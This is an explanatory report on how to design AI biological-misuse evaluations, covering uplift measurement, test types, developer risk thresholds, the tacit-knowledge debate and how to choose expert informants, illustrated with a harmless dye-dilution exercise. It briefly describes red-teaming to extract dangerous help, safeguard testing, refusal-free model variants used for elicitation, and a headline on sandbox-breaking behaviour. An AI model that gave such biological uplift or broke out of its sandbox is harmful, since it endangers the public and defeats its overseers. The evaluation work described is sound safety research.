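# Expert elicitation for designing biological-misuse evaluations of AI models

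## What biological uplift evaluations test and why they need practitioners

A biological uplift evaluation tests whether, and by how much, an AI model would help someone cause harm with biology. The companies that build large general-purpose models run these tests before they release a new one. Some governments run them too. The United Kingdom set up an institute for this purpose in 2023, with chemical and biological capabilities among its main concerns, according to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues.

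Evaluators use exam questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory tasks as stand-ins for making a biological weapon, because they cannot ask people to make one. A stand-in is informative only if it is hard in the same places as the real work, and the people who know where laboratory work is hard are those who have done it. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it without fully putting it into words, so reading the published literature is a poor substitute for asking them. Evaluators therefore need practitioners, meaning people who do the work or have recently done it, whatever their title. Expert elicitation refers to structured procedures for obtaining knowledge or estimates from people with relevant experience.

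### Uplift as a difference from a baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than the same kind of person can do without it, usually with the internet alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift similarly, as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

A model's score on written questions does not measure its uplift, as an invented example from a first-year teaching laboratory shows. Students dilute a food dye in steps, measure how much light each dilution absorbs, and use the readings to work out the strength of an unknown sample. Suppose a model answers 90% of written questions about this procedure correctly. Of 100 students who have only the internet, 60 get the right answer at the bench; of 100 similar students who also have the model, 66 do. The model's uplift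 is therefore 6 percentage points. A second model might answer only 70% of the questions but raise the number of successes to 78, an uplift of 18 points, because it is better at diagnosing a botched dilution from a student's description. The choice of baseline matters as much. If 35 of 100 students succeed with neither the model nor the internet, measuring against that group gives the first model an uplift of 31 points, 25 of which the internet alone would have supplied.

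Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it, which gives a ratio of 66/60 = 1.1 for the first model above. Ratios can be compared between tasks scored in different units, and they are more sensitive where success is rare. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 in 100 is only 4 points, less than in the dye example, but the ratio is 5. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they propose giving such results the closest scrutiny. An infinite ratio is unreliable evidence in small groups, since one lucky success in ten with the model against none in ten without it would produce one. It seems safest to publish the results of both groups so that readers can compute the difference or the ratio.

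They also ask for a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, an evaluator cannot tell whether the people contributed to the result or just passed on the model's answer. The dye exercise can include this condition only for its written part, because the model cannot do the physical work.

### The main kinds of test

The cheapest tests are sets of multiple-choice or long-form questions, which a program or a human marks against a key or a rubric. A widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose 322 questions on practical laboratory know-how come from virologists with doctorates. Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they measure the model alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that they capture little of the back-and-forth between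 a person and a model in actual use.

In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and hours of computing time, and must produce a finished piece of work rather than an answer. These tasks are closer to a real project, but they still take place entirely on a computer.

In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model over a long session. This finds things that no fixed list of questions would. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, however, the exercise tends to stop once harmful material appears, and reports seldom compare the results with what the same people could have done with a search engine.

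Uplift trials do include it. They compare people given the model with similar people without it, which makes them the only one of these methods that measures uplift as defined above. But they are slow. A large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

Developers also test their safeguards, the filters and refusals that are supposed to block harmful requests. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the founding document of a group that brings together evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, distinguishes these tests from other evaluations. A good result shows that the safeguards worked in the configuration tested, but it is no evidence that the model would be unable to help without them. The document also cautions that none of these evaluations, safeguard tests and uplift studies included, measures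 biological risk directly. To infer risk from a result, an evaluator needs evidence that the measured ability would ease a bottleneck on some route to harm or make the harm worse. A high score on a knowledge test may mean little if what holds people back is a lack of materials, laboratory space or practical skill. Evaluators again need practitioners to identify which of these is the obstacle.

### The decisions that rest on the results

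Zhang counted twelve developers that had published safety policies by April 2026. Most of these policies require the company to add specified protections, restrict access, or withhold a model if its abilities cross a stated threshold. For biology, developers commonly ask separately whether the model would help people with basic training do harm by known means and whether it would help capable teams produce new threats.

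Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The definitions can change; Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

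The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, shows how test results inform these judgments. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests.) The model scored 0.58 on the VCT, while the experts who took the test had averaged 0.221. The difference does not measure uplift, because the experts took the test without the model's help. Anthropic concluded from this and its other automated tests only that the model may cross CB-1. It said the question was difficult to settle with full confidence and, as with earlier models, applied the protections as though the model did cross it.

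The answer for CB-2 was no, and the evidence came largely from people. Experts who had worked with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found the model weak at original ideas, over-optimistic in its plans, and prone to mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, likewise concluded that the decision depends mostly on such failures, which the model showed when experts and non-experts red-teamed it.

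Finding that a model provides uplift is different from finding that it crosses a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still placed it below CB-2. A threshold marks how much help, and of what kind, a company will tolerate before it acts, and experiments can't determine where it should be. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision that the next model, released in November, also fell short of CB-2, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because experts' ratings can inform the decision but can't constrain it unless someone has said beforehand what a worrying result would look like.

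Anthropic sells that model in two forms. In the widely available one, Fable 5.2, filters block most biology research tasks and a weaker model answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Biomedical organisations must apply for the less restricted form (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An evaluation that overstates the danger wastes legitimate researchers' time, but understating the danger may do much more harm.

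### Settling the threat model first

A threat model is a stated assumption about who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what general route. Zhang describes the actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Test designers also have to specify which stage of the work they are testing, since planning an experiment and fixing a failed one call for different help.

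Developers' policies differ in how they describe the person who might misuse a model. In Zhang's survey, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", that of the Emirati company G42 to an individual with only introductory biology experience, and OpenAI's to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's definition doesn't match the stricter sense of a novice as someone with little or no laboratory experience. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor for biological harm.

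This gap causes problems as soon as an interview begins. An experienced technician can't say what is hard about the dye exercise without knowing who is attempting it. For someone who has never held a pipette, the hard part may be drawing up the same volume twice. A trained chemist without the instrument that measures absorbance has a different problem, and a well-equipped team with a month to spare has hardly any. If the technician isn't told which of these to imagine, they will choose for themselves, quite possibly picturing a former student, and the next interviewee will picture someone else, so the evaluator ends up with answers to different questions. The problem is worse for probability estimates, because nobody can say how likely success is until the person, the equipment and the number of weeks are specified.

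Fixing the threat model before the interviews also guards against choosing an actor to suit the findings. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial for the same reason.

A threat model does not have to name a pathogen. It can describe "two people with science degrees, a modest budget and six months, at the stage of finding out why an experiment failed", which is enough for an interview and safer than naming an organism. Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluations should assess capabilities rather than specific pathogens or threat scenarios, since it is futile to predict just how a future terrorist or hostile state would misuse biology. Their objection is mainly to lists of named pathogens, but part of it still applies here, because a test built around one imagined actor may miss what the AI model does for another. This concern is worth taking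 seriously because, according to the Mythos 5.1 card, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried them forward. The practical answer is to write several threat models and keep their interviews and results separate.

### What experts are for

Evaluators use experts in three ways but often don't distinguish between them. One is as a source of knowledge about the work, including where it goes wrong, what a competent person notices, and which steps are harder than they look in textbooks. Good test questions come from this knowledge.

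Practitioners can also estimate quantities that nobody has measured. Graders of an exercise with Mythos 5.2 judged that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for those made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, according to figures that thezvi quotes from Anthropic's card. These estimates of uplift may be good, but the graders did not observe the unaided work, so a control group would provide better evidence.

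Finally, experts take tests and grade them. Their own results form an expert baseline, such as the 0.221 on the VCT, against which evaluators compare a model. As graders, they apply a rubric to work by a model or by people using it, and their ratings can differ widely. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

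An expert who is good at one of these jobs may not be good at another. A technician who has run a procedure every week for ten years may know a great deal about how it fails but be unable to judge whether a beginner's chance of success is 5% or 25%. An evaluator therefore has to decide what they need an expert to do before deciding whether someone is expert enough.

Expert elicitation draws on people, but AI researchers also speak of capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance through better prompts, more tools, more attempts or more computing time. NTI points out that a low score helps to rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the evaluators had drawn out the model's best performance. It adds that merely setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score. For much of its testing, Anthropic used a version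 of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer looks less able than it is. Practitioners can help with capability elicitation too. Scientists on Anthropic's staff who joined the red-teaming found that they had to use their own expertise to frame questions that got useful answers.

Once the threat model is settled, the evaluators choose which experts to ask and interview them about how the biological work is done and where it fails. They then obtain estimates of important quantities that nobody has measured. They use the interviews to write questions and tasks, which other experts attempt to provide a baseline for the model's score. Where they can, they check the experts' claims against trials with people, and they report how they reached their conclusions in as much detail as safety permits.

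## Book knowledge and hands-on skill in the laboratory

A student who has memorised the instructions for the dye exercise can explain every step and still produce useless readings. The instructions are explicit knowledge, which people have written down or could easily put into words. The rest of a competent student's knowledge is tacit. Researchers who study biological weapons disagree about how much tacit knowledge such work requires, how long it takes to learn, and whether an AI model can supply it. If beginners fail mainly because they lack information that someone could have told them, a model trained on enough text may remove the obstacle. Good advice will help less if the missing knowledge is physical skill or is spread across a team, and a written test will reveal little about knowledge of that kind.

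### Where the distinction comes from

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up the idea in 1966 with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face in a crowd, or drive through traffic, without being able to state the rules they follow. Stephen Turner's *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) also traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 described buyers and sellers acting on local knowledge that they often cannot fully express. Polanyi was more interested in science, and thought that researchers depend on both explicit methods and the habits and standards they pick up by working within a tradition.

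The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by another route. In his first published paper, in 1974, he described how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which seemed to him more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him that tacit knowledge was what he was writing about. He later divided it into three kinds:

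- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, as in riding a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge consists of judgments that people absorb by living in a society. A machine could do much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal before it is unacceptable is a social standard.

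In Collins's view, people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but not collective tacit knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. Making somatic knowledge explicit would still do little to help people learn the skill. An engineer might one day describe everything a cyclist's muscles do, but nobody would learn to ride by reading the description.

Collins also observes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them, because in each case the learner needs contact with someone who knows. Evaluators can therefore mistake a gap in the written instructions for a lack of hands-on skill. For example, a technician may report that a step in the dye exercise "takes a feel for it" when one more sentence in the instructions would have solved the student's problem.

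### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

Biosecurity researchers mostly use different names. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) credits these names to a 2014 article by Revill and Jefferson.

Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that someone could put into words but that is hard to find in writing. For example, before placing a dyed sample in the instrument that measures its color, an experienced technician wipes fingerprints off the small clear container, because a smudge blocks light and makes the dye look stronger than it is. The technician could explain this in one sentence, but written instructions may omit it.

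Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. To draw up the same volume twenty times with a pipette, a student has to press and release the plunger at a steady speed and feel where to stop. They can read about this in a minute but will still do it badly at first. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before they can pipette properly, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI that draws on interviews with specialists.

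Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team or institution rather than to any single member. Suppose a university runs the dye exercise for 200 students a week. One person prepares the stock solution, another looks after the instruments, and the demonstrators know where students tend to fall behind. They all adjust to one another, partly without noticing. If two of them leave in the same month, the exercise may run badly for a term, even if both left good notes.

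Weak knowledge in this scheme is close to Collins's relational kind, and somatic means the same in both. Communal knowledge is narrower than his collective kind because it belongs to a team rather than a society. Researchers disagree on what it covers. Sandbrink says it emerges where several fields of expertise meet, so he expects that a model with knowledge across many disciplines could lower both the communal and weak knowledge barriers while leaving the somatic one largely untouched. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, uses the term for knowledge that a team creates by working together, that exceeds the sum of what its members know, and that tends to disappear when they separate.

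Sandbrink's prediction about AI seems right for breadth of expertise, but it doesn't apply to a team's shared history. A model with knowledge of both chemistry and optics can answer questions that a student would otherwise have to take to two people, but it can't provide the fact that the second instrument reads low in the afternoon unless someone has recorded it.

### Talking about a practice and carrying it out

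In the mid-1990s Collins began spending long periods among gravitational-wave physicists. By the end of the decade he was discussing technical matters with them as they did with each other, although he was no physicist. In 2000 he argued at length with the director of LIGO, a project to build very large detectors, about whether tests on a small prototype had taught the team enough to go ahead. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise.

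Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, base the idea on separating language from practice. A community needs both to develop its understanding of the world, but they argue that an individual can acquire that understanding through conversation alone. Their first example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet Sacks reported that she spoke with complete fluency.

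Collins and Evans derive a conjecture from this, the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone with interactional expertise alone could in principle do as well as a full practitioner in any test that involves only language. They did not really believe it when they began looking for where it failed in 2007. They ran imitation games with blind people, in which a judge asks questions and tries to tell who has the relevant experience and who is pretending. To their surprise, they found no point at which the hypothesis failed. They have since come to think that it needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development. It is also hard to test, because the experimenter has to show that those who pass learned purely from talk and that those who fail had a proper chance to learn.

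If the hypothesis is even roughly right, a written exam cannot distinguish a person who can do the work from one who has spent years listening to people who do it. Interviews have the same limit, because a professor who last held a pipette fifteen years ago may describe the dye exercise as convincingly as the technician who runs it every week.

Collins and Evans argue that conversation can teach someone to understand a practice but not how to do it, so a model's high score does not show that its users could do the work. But an adviser may need only understanding, which they think can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. A model with that level of understanding could be a very useful adviser to someone who already had the hands-on skill.

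The theory of interactional expertise concerns people who learn by taking part in a community's conversation, so treating models as interactional experts needs further argument. Collins held in the 1990s that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised in this way. Models are now far more fluent than the systems he was discussing, but they learn mostly from records, and practitioners tell each other a good deal that nobody records.

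### How long the skills take to learn

The types above sort knowledge by how hard it is to put into words. Jia, Bostock and Mak sort it by how long it takes to acquire in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026. The two orderings can differ. For example, the movement of a thumb on a plunger is almost impossible to describe but fairly quick to learn. The table lists their five levels, the time each takes to acquire, and a harmless counterpart for each from the dye exercise.

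| Skill | Counterpart in the dye exercise | Time to acquire, for laboratory work in general |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Drawing up the same volume repeatedly | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a workflow | Finishing all the dilutions and readings in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Seeing that a smudge has spoiled a reading | Weeks to months |
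| Adapting a procedure | Making the exercise work with a different instrument | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new failures | Finding out why careful work gives wrong results when no guide covers the problem | Years |

The authors present the times as their professional judgment, not as measurements. They and their colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. A student would learn the dye versions in less time than most of those shown.

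Jia and colleagues call the easy end of the range "routine execution" and the hard end "expert judgment". They think writers on tacit knowledge are often discussing the hard end, and that using one name for the whole range makes a single barrier look higher than it is.

Where a skill belongs in the table can depend on the learner. Olvera says a practised scientist would notice a bubble that throws off a light-absorbance reading. A commenter on the essay, who said they had worked with DNA, replied that introductory chemistry courses teach students to look out for bubbles. They could both be right, since this knowledge is explicit for someone who took the course but tacit for someone who taught themselves from instruction sheets that never mention it.

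### Three positions on the barrier

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks that current assessments give far too much weight to explicit knowledge, the kind that people can express in words or formulas. The writers of a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory procedure, can include only this kind of knowledge, and they may not realise that some of their own habits are essential to its success. They also write for a particular laboratory, and the next one has different water, equipment and staff. If the colour of a dye depended slightly on the acidity of the water, students in another city could follow the protocol perfectly and get different readings.

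Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. An institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan that was to produce it. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon from these alone and took five years to succeed. Scientists from the institute had to work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and three of the five years were spent adapting the process to the site through further experiments. The final product still differed from the original. She reports that in a second transfer the receiving staff also failed until the designers came in person.

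She concludes that people without enough background knowledge cannot judge whether an AI model's advice is correct, and that even correct advice only adds explicit information, which does not train anyone's hands or adjust a procedure to local conditions. The first point agrees with what Anthropic reported about users of Mythos 5.1. Olvera takes a similar view of the barrier, comparing biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing repeatedly under supervision.

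Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In a June 2025 preprint, they described tacit knowledge as skill gained through hands-on experience that people cannot easily put into words. Turner explains that, on their view, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. Brent and McKelvey propose dividing what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and asking, for each, whether a model could give useful guidance in words.

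In the dye exercise, for example, "a feel for the pipette" might become a short list of instructions telling the student to hold the pipette upright, press only to the first point of resistance, release slowly, and check the result by weighing several portions of water. A model can provide all of these instructions. Practitioners might object that the list doesn't cover the whole skill, and they would probably be right, but the last instruction partly answers them, because a student who can measure their own errors can practise without a teacher.

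Brent and McKelvey cite the case of a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on material he found online. Turner's summary shows that he did more than follow instructions, since he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his work was more complex than the relevant biology. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a biological task. This supports their claim about what a model can state, and later models are more capable, but it doesn't show whether an untrained person could act on the guidance. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects that models can substitute for knowledge that was previously tacit and took decades of experience to acquire.

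Jia and colleagues take a third position. They accept that the need for expert judgment is a legitimate barrier for novices, since developing it often requires years of practice and access to mentors, but they object when others extend this argument to basic skills. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in biological engineering. Amateurs, some of them teenagers, have also worked successfully in community and home laboratories, they note. They add that training materials are easy to find, that a novice can become competent within weeks, and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

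These figures show that basic laboratory skill is common, so it would be odd for a threat model to assume that no member of a small group could have it. The figures are weaker evidence that a person can learn it alone in a few weeks, because most graduates had teachers, equipped laboratories and several years. The amateurs are a better comparison, but those who gave up seldom write about their attempts.

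Their wider conclusion also depends heavily on the premise that the simplest routes to harm require only foundational skills. Outsiders can't check this from the published account, and publishing the details needed to check it would be unsafe. An evaluator with suitable access would have to ask practitioners in confidence.

### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the dispute is over what "tacit knowledge" means. Jia and colleagues include muscle memory in it, so they can say that people acquire some of it in weeks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that people cannot pass such knowledge on through a document. Both claims are true of pipetting. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone states it, so the category shrinks whenever a model explains part of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who treat the whole category as a set of tips that a better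 tool could convey. She grants that colleagues working side by side can make one form of tacit knowledge explicit, but denies that the other forms reduce to that one.

Specialists have argued for years over the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) concentrates on Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge because it shows how ambiguous that boundary is, and *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions both the category's definition and its name. Collins's own answer is the most useful for evaluators. He sees no puzzle in knowledge being tacit at one time and explicit at another. Until someone explains it, a learner has to acquire it in the ways tacit knowledge is passed on. The practical question is then whether a particular person has the knowledge and, if not, how they could get it in the time available.

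The same confusion appears in how tests are labelled. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions, claims to cover some types of tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a score of 69% on a set of questions about "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Both are old, and current models are much stronger. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, a question with a written answer cannot test tacit knowledge. It can test the weak type, so "tacit knowledge" in the name of a written test is best understood as meaning that type.

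Agreeing on terms would not settle the factual question of how serious an obstacle remains after a model has explained everything it can. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, present evidence from a trial in which wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held novices back.

The parties also have different stages of the work in mind. Jia and colleagues discuss novices who follow laboratory procedures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a whole programme, whose stages require different skills and have to fit together. She criticises assessments that cover only the first stage. Brent and McKelvey also want tests that cover more of the work.

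The choice of stage matters because a large improvement at one stage may be a poor guide to success in the project as a whole. Suppose that a student project has four stages and that a beginner succeeds at each one half of the time. The beginner's chance of getting through all four in a single attempt is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90% nearly doubles the total, to 11%, but the beginner still fails almost nine times out of ten.

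Now suppose the beginner has no model but can try each stage up to three times. The chance of passing each stage becomes 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and the chance of completing the project rises to 59%. Such persistence is central to Brent and McKelvey's Norwegian case. Retrying helps this much only if the beginner can tell straight away that a stage has failed. If mistakes show up only at the end, and there is time for three complete attempts, the chance of completing the project is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)³, or about 18%.

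The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance of success for a beginner who repeats the same mistake. Even so, it suggests that noticing failure early may matter more than manual skill. Jia and colleagues place recognizing common failures in the middle of their range, at weeks to months. A model might shorten that time for a user who can describe or photograph what went wrong.

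It is also unclear how much we can infer about individuals from a state programme. Trained staff with protocols, samples and a production plant took five years, which could suggest that a few amateurs would have little hope. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that small covert groups are even worse placed, because most begin with little relevant expertise and organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that make learning harder. But the Soviet staff had to make a specified product in an industrial plant, and a smaller, less demanding task may not be as difficult. The transfer also took place long before anyone could ask a model questions.

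Not all of the five years is evidence about tacit knowledge, either. The visiting scientists supplied something that the plant's staff lacked, although the public account does not show how much of it they could have written down. During the three years of adaptation, however, nobody yet knew how to make the process work at the new site, so the designers could not have explained it. A model might help plan the experiments needed to find out, but people would still have to run them and wait for the results.

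The Norwegian case has the opposite weakness. It shows that one untrained person managed a demanding technical project, but Brent and McKelvey chose it because he succeeded, and we don't know from it how many others tried and failed. The project was also in chemistry rather than biology. Olvera notes that living contaminants multiply, whereas a trace of impurity in a chemical usually stays a trace. A fair reading is that the Soviet case should lower confidence that documents alone are enough, and the Norwegian case should lower confidence that the lack of a degree is a safeguard, though neither comes near to giving a probability.

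Some of the disagreement may come from picturing different users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an ongoing debate about whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make people with expertise more efficient or mainly enable novices. Someone who already has the somatic skill needs only the knowledge a model can put into words, so the barrier Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes could be substantial for a novice but low for a trained technician working in an unfamiliar area.

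Automation could change which skills a user needs. Sandbrink expected that laboratory robots, directed in ordinary language, might eventually remove the somatic barrier. Even the most sceptical biosecurity specialists Olvera interviewed thought general-purpose robots could one day make expertise easier to transfer, though present systems need expert calibration for each new workflow. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making a request needs less know-how than before, but people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and stepped in when some of the equipment failed. The operators now have the hands-on knowledge, so anyone writing a threat model has to state whether the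 actor could use such a facility.

### Which tests reach which knowledge

In an OECD chapter on comparing human and machine skills, Ackerman notes that real-world tasks typically draw on both factual knowledge and knowledge of how to do things, and often on tacit knowledge as well. A single test format is therefore unlikely to cover a whole task. Written questions can test explicit knowledge. They can also test weak tacit knowledge if a practitioner has first described it, but experts tend to leave out steps they no longer notice. Pictures and video add cues that people find easier to see than to describe.

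Bodily skill shows only when someone does the work, so a hands-on test has to measure people who use the model. A team exercise can reveal some communal knowledge if the members have worked together long enough to have any. An evaluator can't test in advance for know-how that people will discover only by working at a particular site, or recreate in a short exercise the habits that an institution has built up over years.

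| Type of knowledge | Example | Test that can reach it | What the test still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The formula for a dilution | Text | Whether the person applies it correctly at the bench |
| Weak tacit, easily put into words | Wiping fingerprints off the sample container | Text, with content from practitioners | Points that no practitioner thought to mention |
| Weak tacit, easier to see than to describe | Recognising a badly mixed sample | Images or video | Whether the person would notice it without a prompt |
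| Somatic | Releasing the plunger at a steady speed | Hands-on work | How far the person would improve with more practice |
| Communal, within a small team | Staff adjusting to one another during a busy practical | Team exercise, in part | Know-how that takes longer to form than the exercise lasts |
| Communal, within an institution | The working habits of a long-established teaching laboratory | None | All of it, although interviews may give some indication |
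| Local know-how that nobody yet has | How the exercise will behave with a new instrument and different water | None in advance | All of it, until someone does the work on site |

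## Choosing whom to interview: what credentials and experience show

Studies that consult experts usually describe them by sector or qualification. NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan*, a three-year forecast of developments in AI and the life sciences, draws on 21 experts from academia, industry and policy. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI counts people as experts for its biology tests if they have a doctorate in a relevant discipline and at least a year of laboratory experience. These descriptions may suit the studies' purposes, but they don't show whether the experts had done the specific tasks in a threat model, or how recently. A virologist with ten years of laboratory experience may never have trained a beginner or fixed a faulty instrument.

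### Building the sample from tasks

To sample by task, an evaluator picks one stage of one threat model and lists what people at that stage would have to do. Each entry should be an action that a candidate can say they have or haven't performed. "Laboratory skills" is too broad, while "preparing a series of dilutions" is about right. The list for a real threat model may be sensitive, in which case recruiters can use more general wording, such as "finding out why a measurement failed", and share the details only with people they have vetted.

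The recruiter asks every candidate the same five questions about each task. The grid below shows the answers of an imaginary technician who has looked after a teaching laboratory for six years.

| Task | Did it personally? | How recently? | How often? | Taught it? | Saw it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the stock solution of dye | Yes | Last week | Weekly in term | No | Twice |
| Pipetting a series of dilutions | Yes | Last month | Monthly | Yes, to several hundred students | Every week |
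| Measuring how much light each dilution absorbs | Yes | Yesterday | Daily | Yes | Every week |
| Calculating the strength of the unknown sample | As a student | Eight years ago | A few times | No | Not that they remember |
| Adapting the exercise to a different instrument | Helped a colleague | Three years ago | Once | No | Yes, on the first two attempts |
| Finding out why careful work gives wrong readings | Yes | In the spring | Two or three times a year | No | Yes, and one case is still unexplained |

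This technician is a good source on dilutions and measurements because they have done both recently and watched many students get them wrong. They are a poor source on the calculation, and their only experience of adapting the exercise comes from one occasion when someone else was in charge. A recruiter who relied on job title would probably have asked them about all six tasks.

More practice does not always make someone a better informant. Someone who does a task every day may no longer notice much of what they do, while someone who did it twice last month may remember exactly what confused them. Teachers see mistakes they would never make themselves. Experience of failure also matters, because someone who has only seen a procedure succeed can describe the steps but not the signs of trouble.

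By comparing the grids, the evaluator can see which tasks nobody covers. A reasonable rule of thumb is to find, for each task, at least two people who have done it recently in different workplaces and one who has watched beginners attempt it. An evaluator with only one informant can easily mistake a laboratory's habit for a requirement of the work. If nobody covers a task by the end of the search, the evaluator should note this in the final report.

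OpenAI applied a condition of this kind in one of its tests by asking experts to write out procedures that they had personally used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online. This is a stricter requirement than a doctorate. *What is an expert?* (Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, 2013) goes further for taxonomists, the biologists who identify and classify species. It treats expertise as a system of interacting factors and combines them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to quantify each person's expertise. The grid has no overall score, which is an advantage here because an average would hide that someone is strong on one task and has never tried another.

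### What different groups tend to know and miss

Job titles still help a recruiter decide where to look. The table below gives rough expectations based on what each job exposes people to. An individual's grid should override these expectations.

| Group | Tends to know | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Senior investigators | Which approaches a field has tried and dropped; how to organise a project; whom to ask | Current bench detail; the failed attempts that their staff never mentioned |
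| Postdoctoral researchers | Current methods; how to adapt a published procedure; recent failures | What beginners find hard; work outside their own project |
| Technicians | Routine execution; the quirks of instruments; recurring mistakes | Why a step is there; how to redesign a procedure |
| Production engineers | How to get the same result every time and in larger quantities | How people improvise without industrial equipment |
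| Biosafety staff | Accidents and near misses; how practice differs between laboratories | Whether the experiments worked, and why |
| Teachers of beginners | Common first errors and how long they take to correct | How people manage without a teacher; advanced work |
| People who recently learned | Which instructions were missing or confusing | Rare failures; whether their own difficulties were typical |
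| Policy specialists | Past cases; the motives and resources of possible attackers; regulation | What the work is like, unless they have done it |

Biosafety officers know a great deal about laboratories, but much of that knowledge is about controlling materials. Gillum (2023), in *Making of a Biosafety Officer*, describes counting every vial in a freezer with a veterinarian and filling in the logbook, to check that no vials of a dangerous pathogen were missing. Gillum had been in the profession for more than 15 years by then. Someone with this background can explain how a laboratory keeps track of its materials, but may never have run experiments with those materials.

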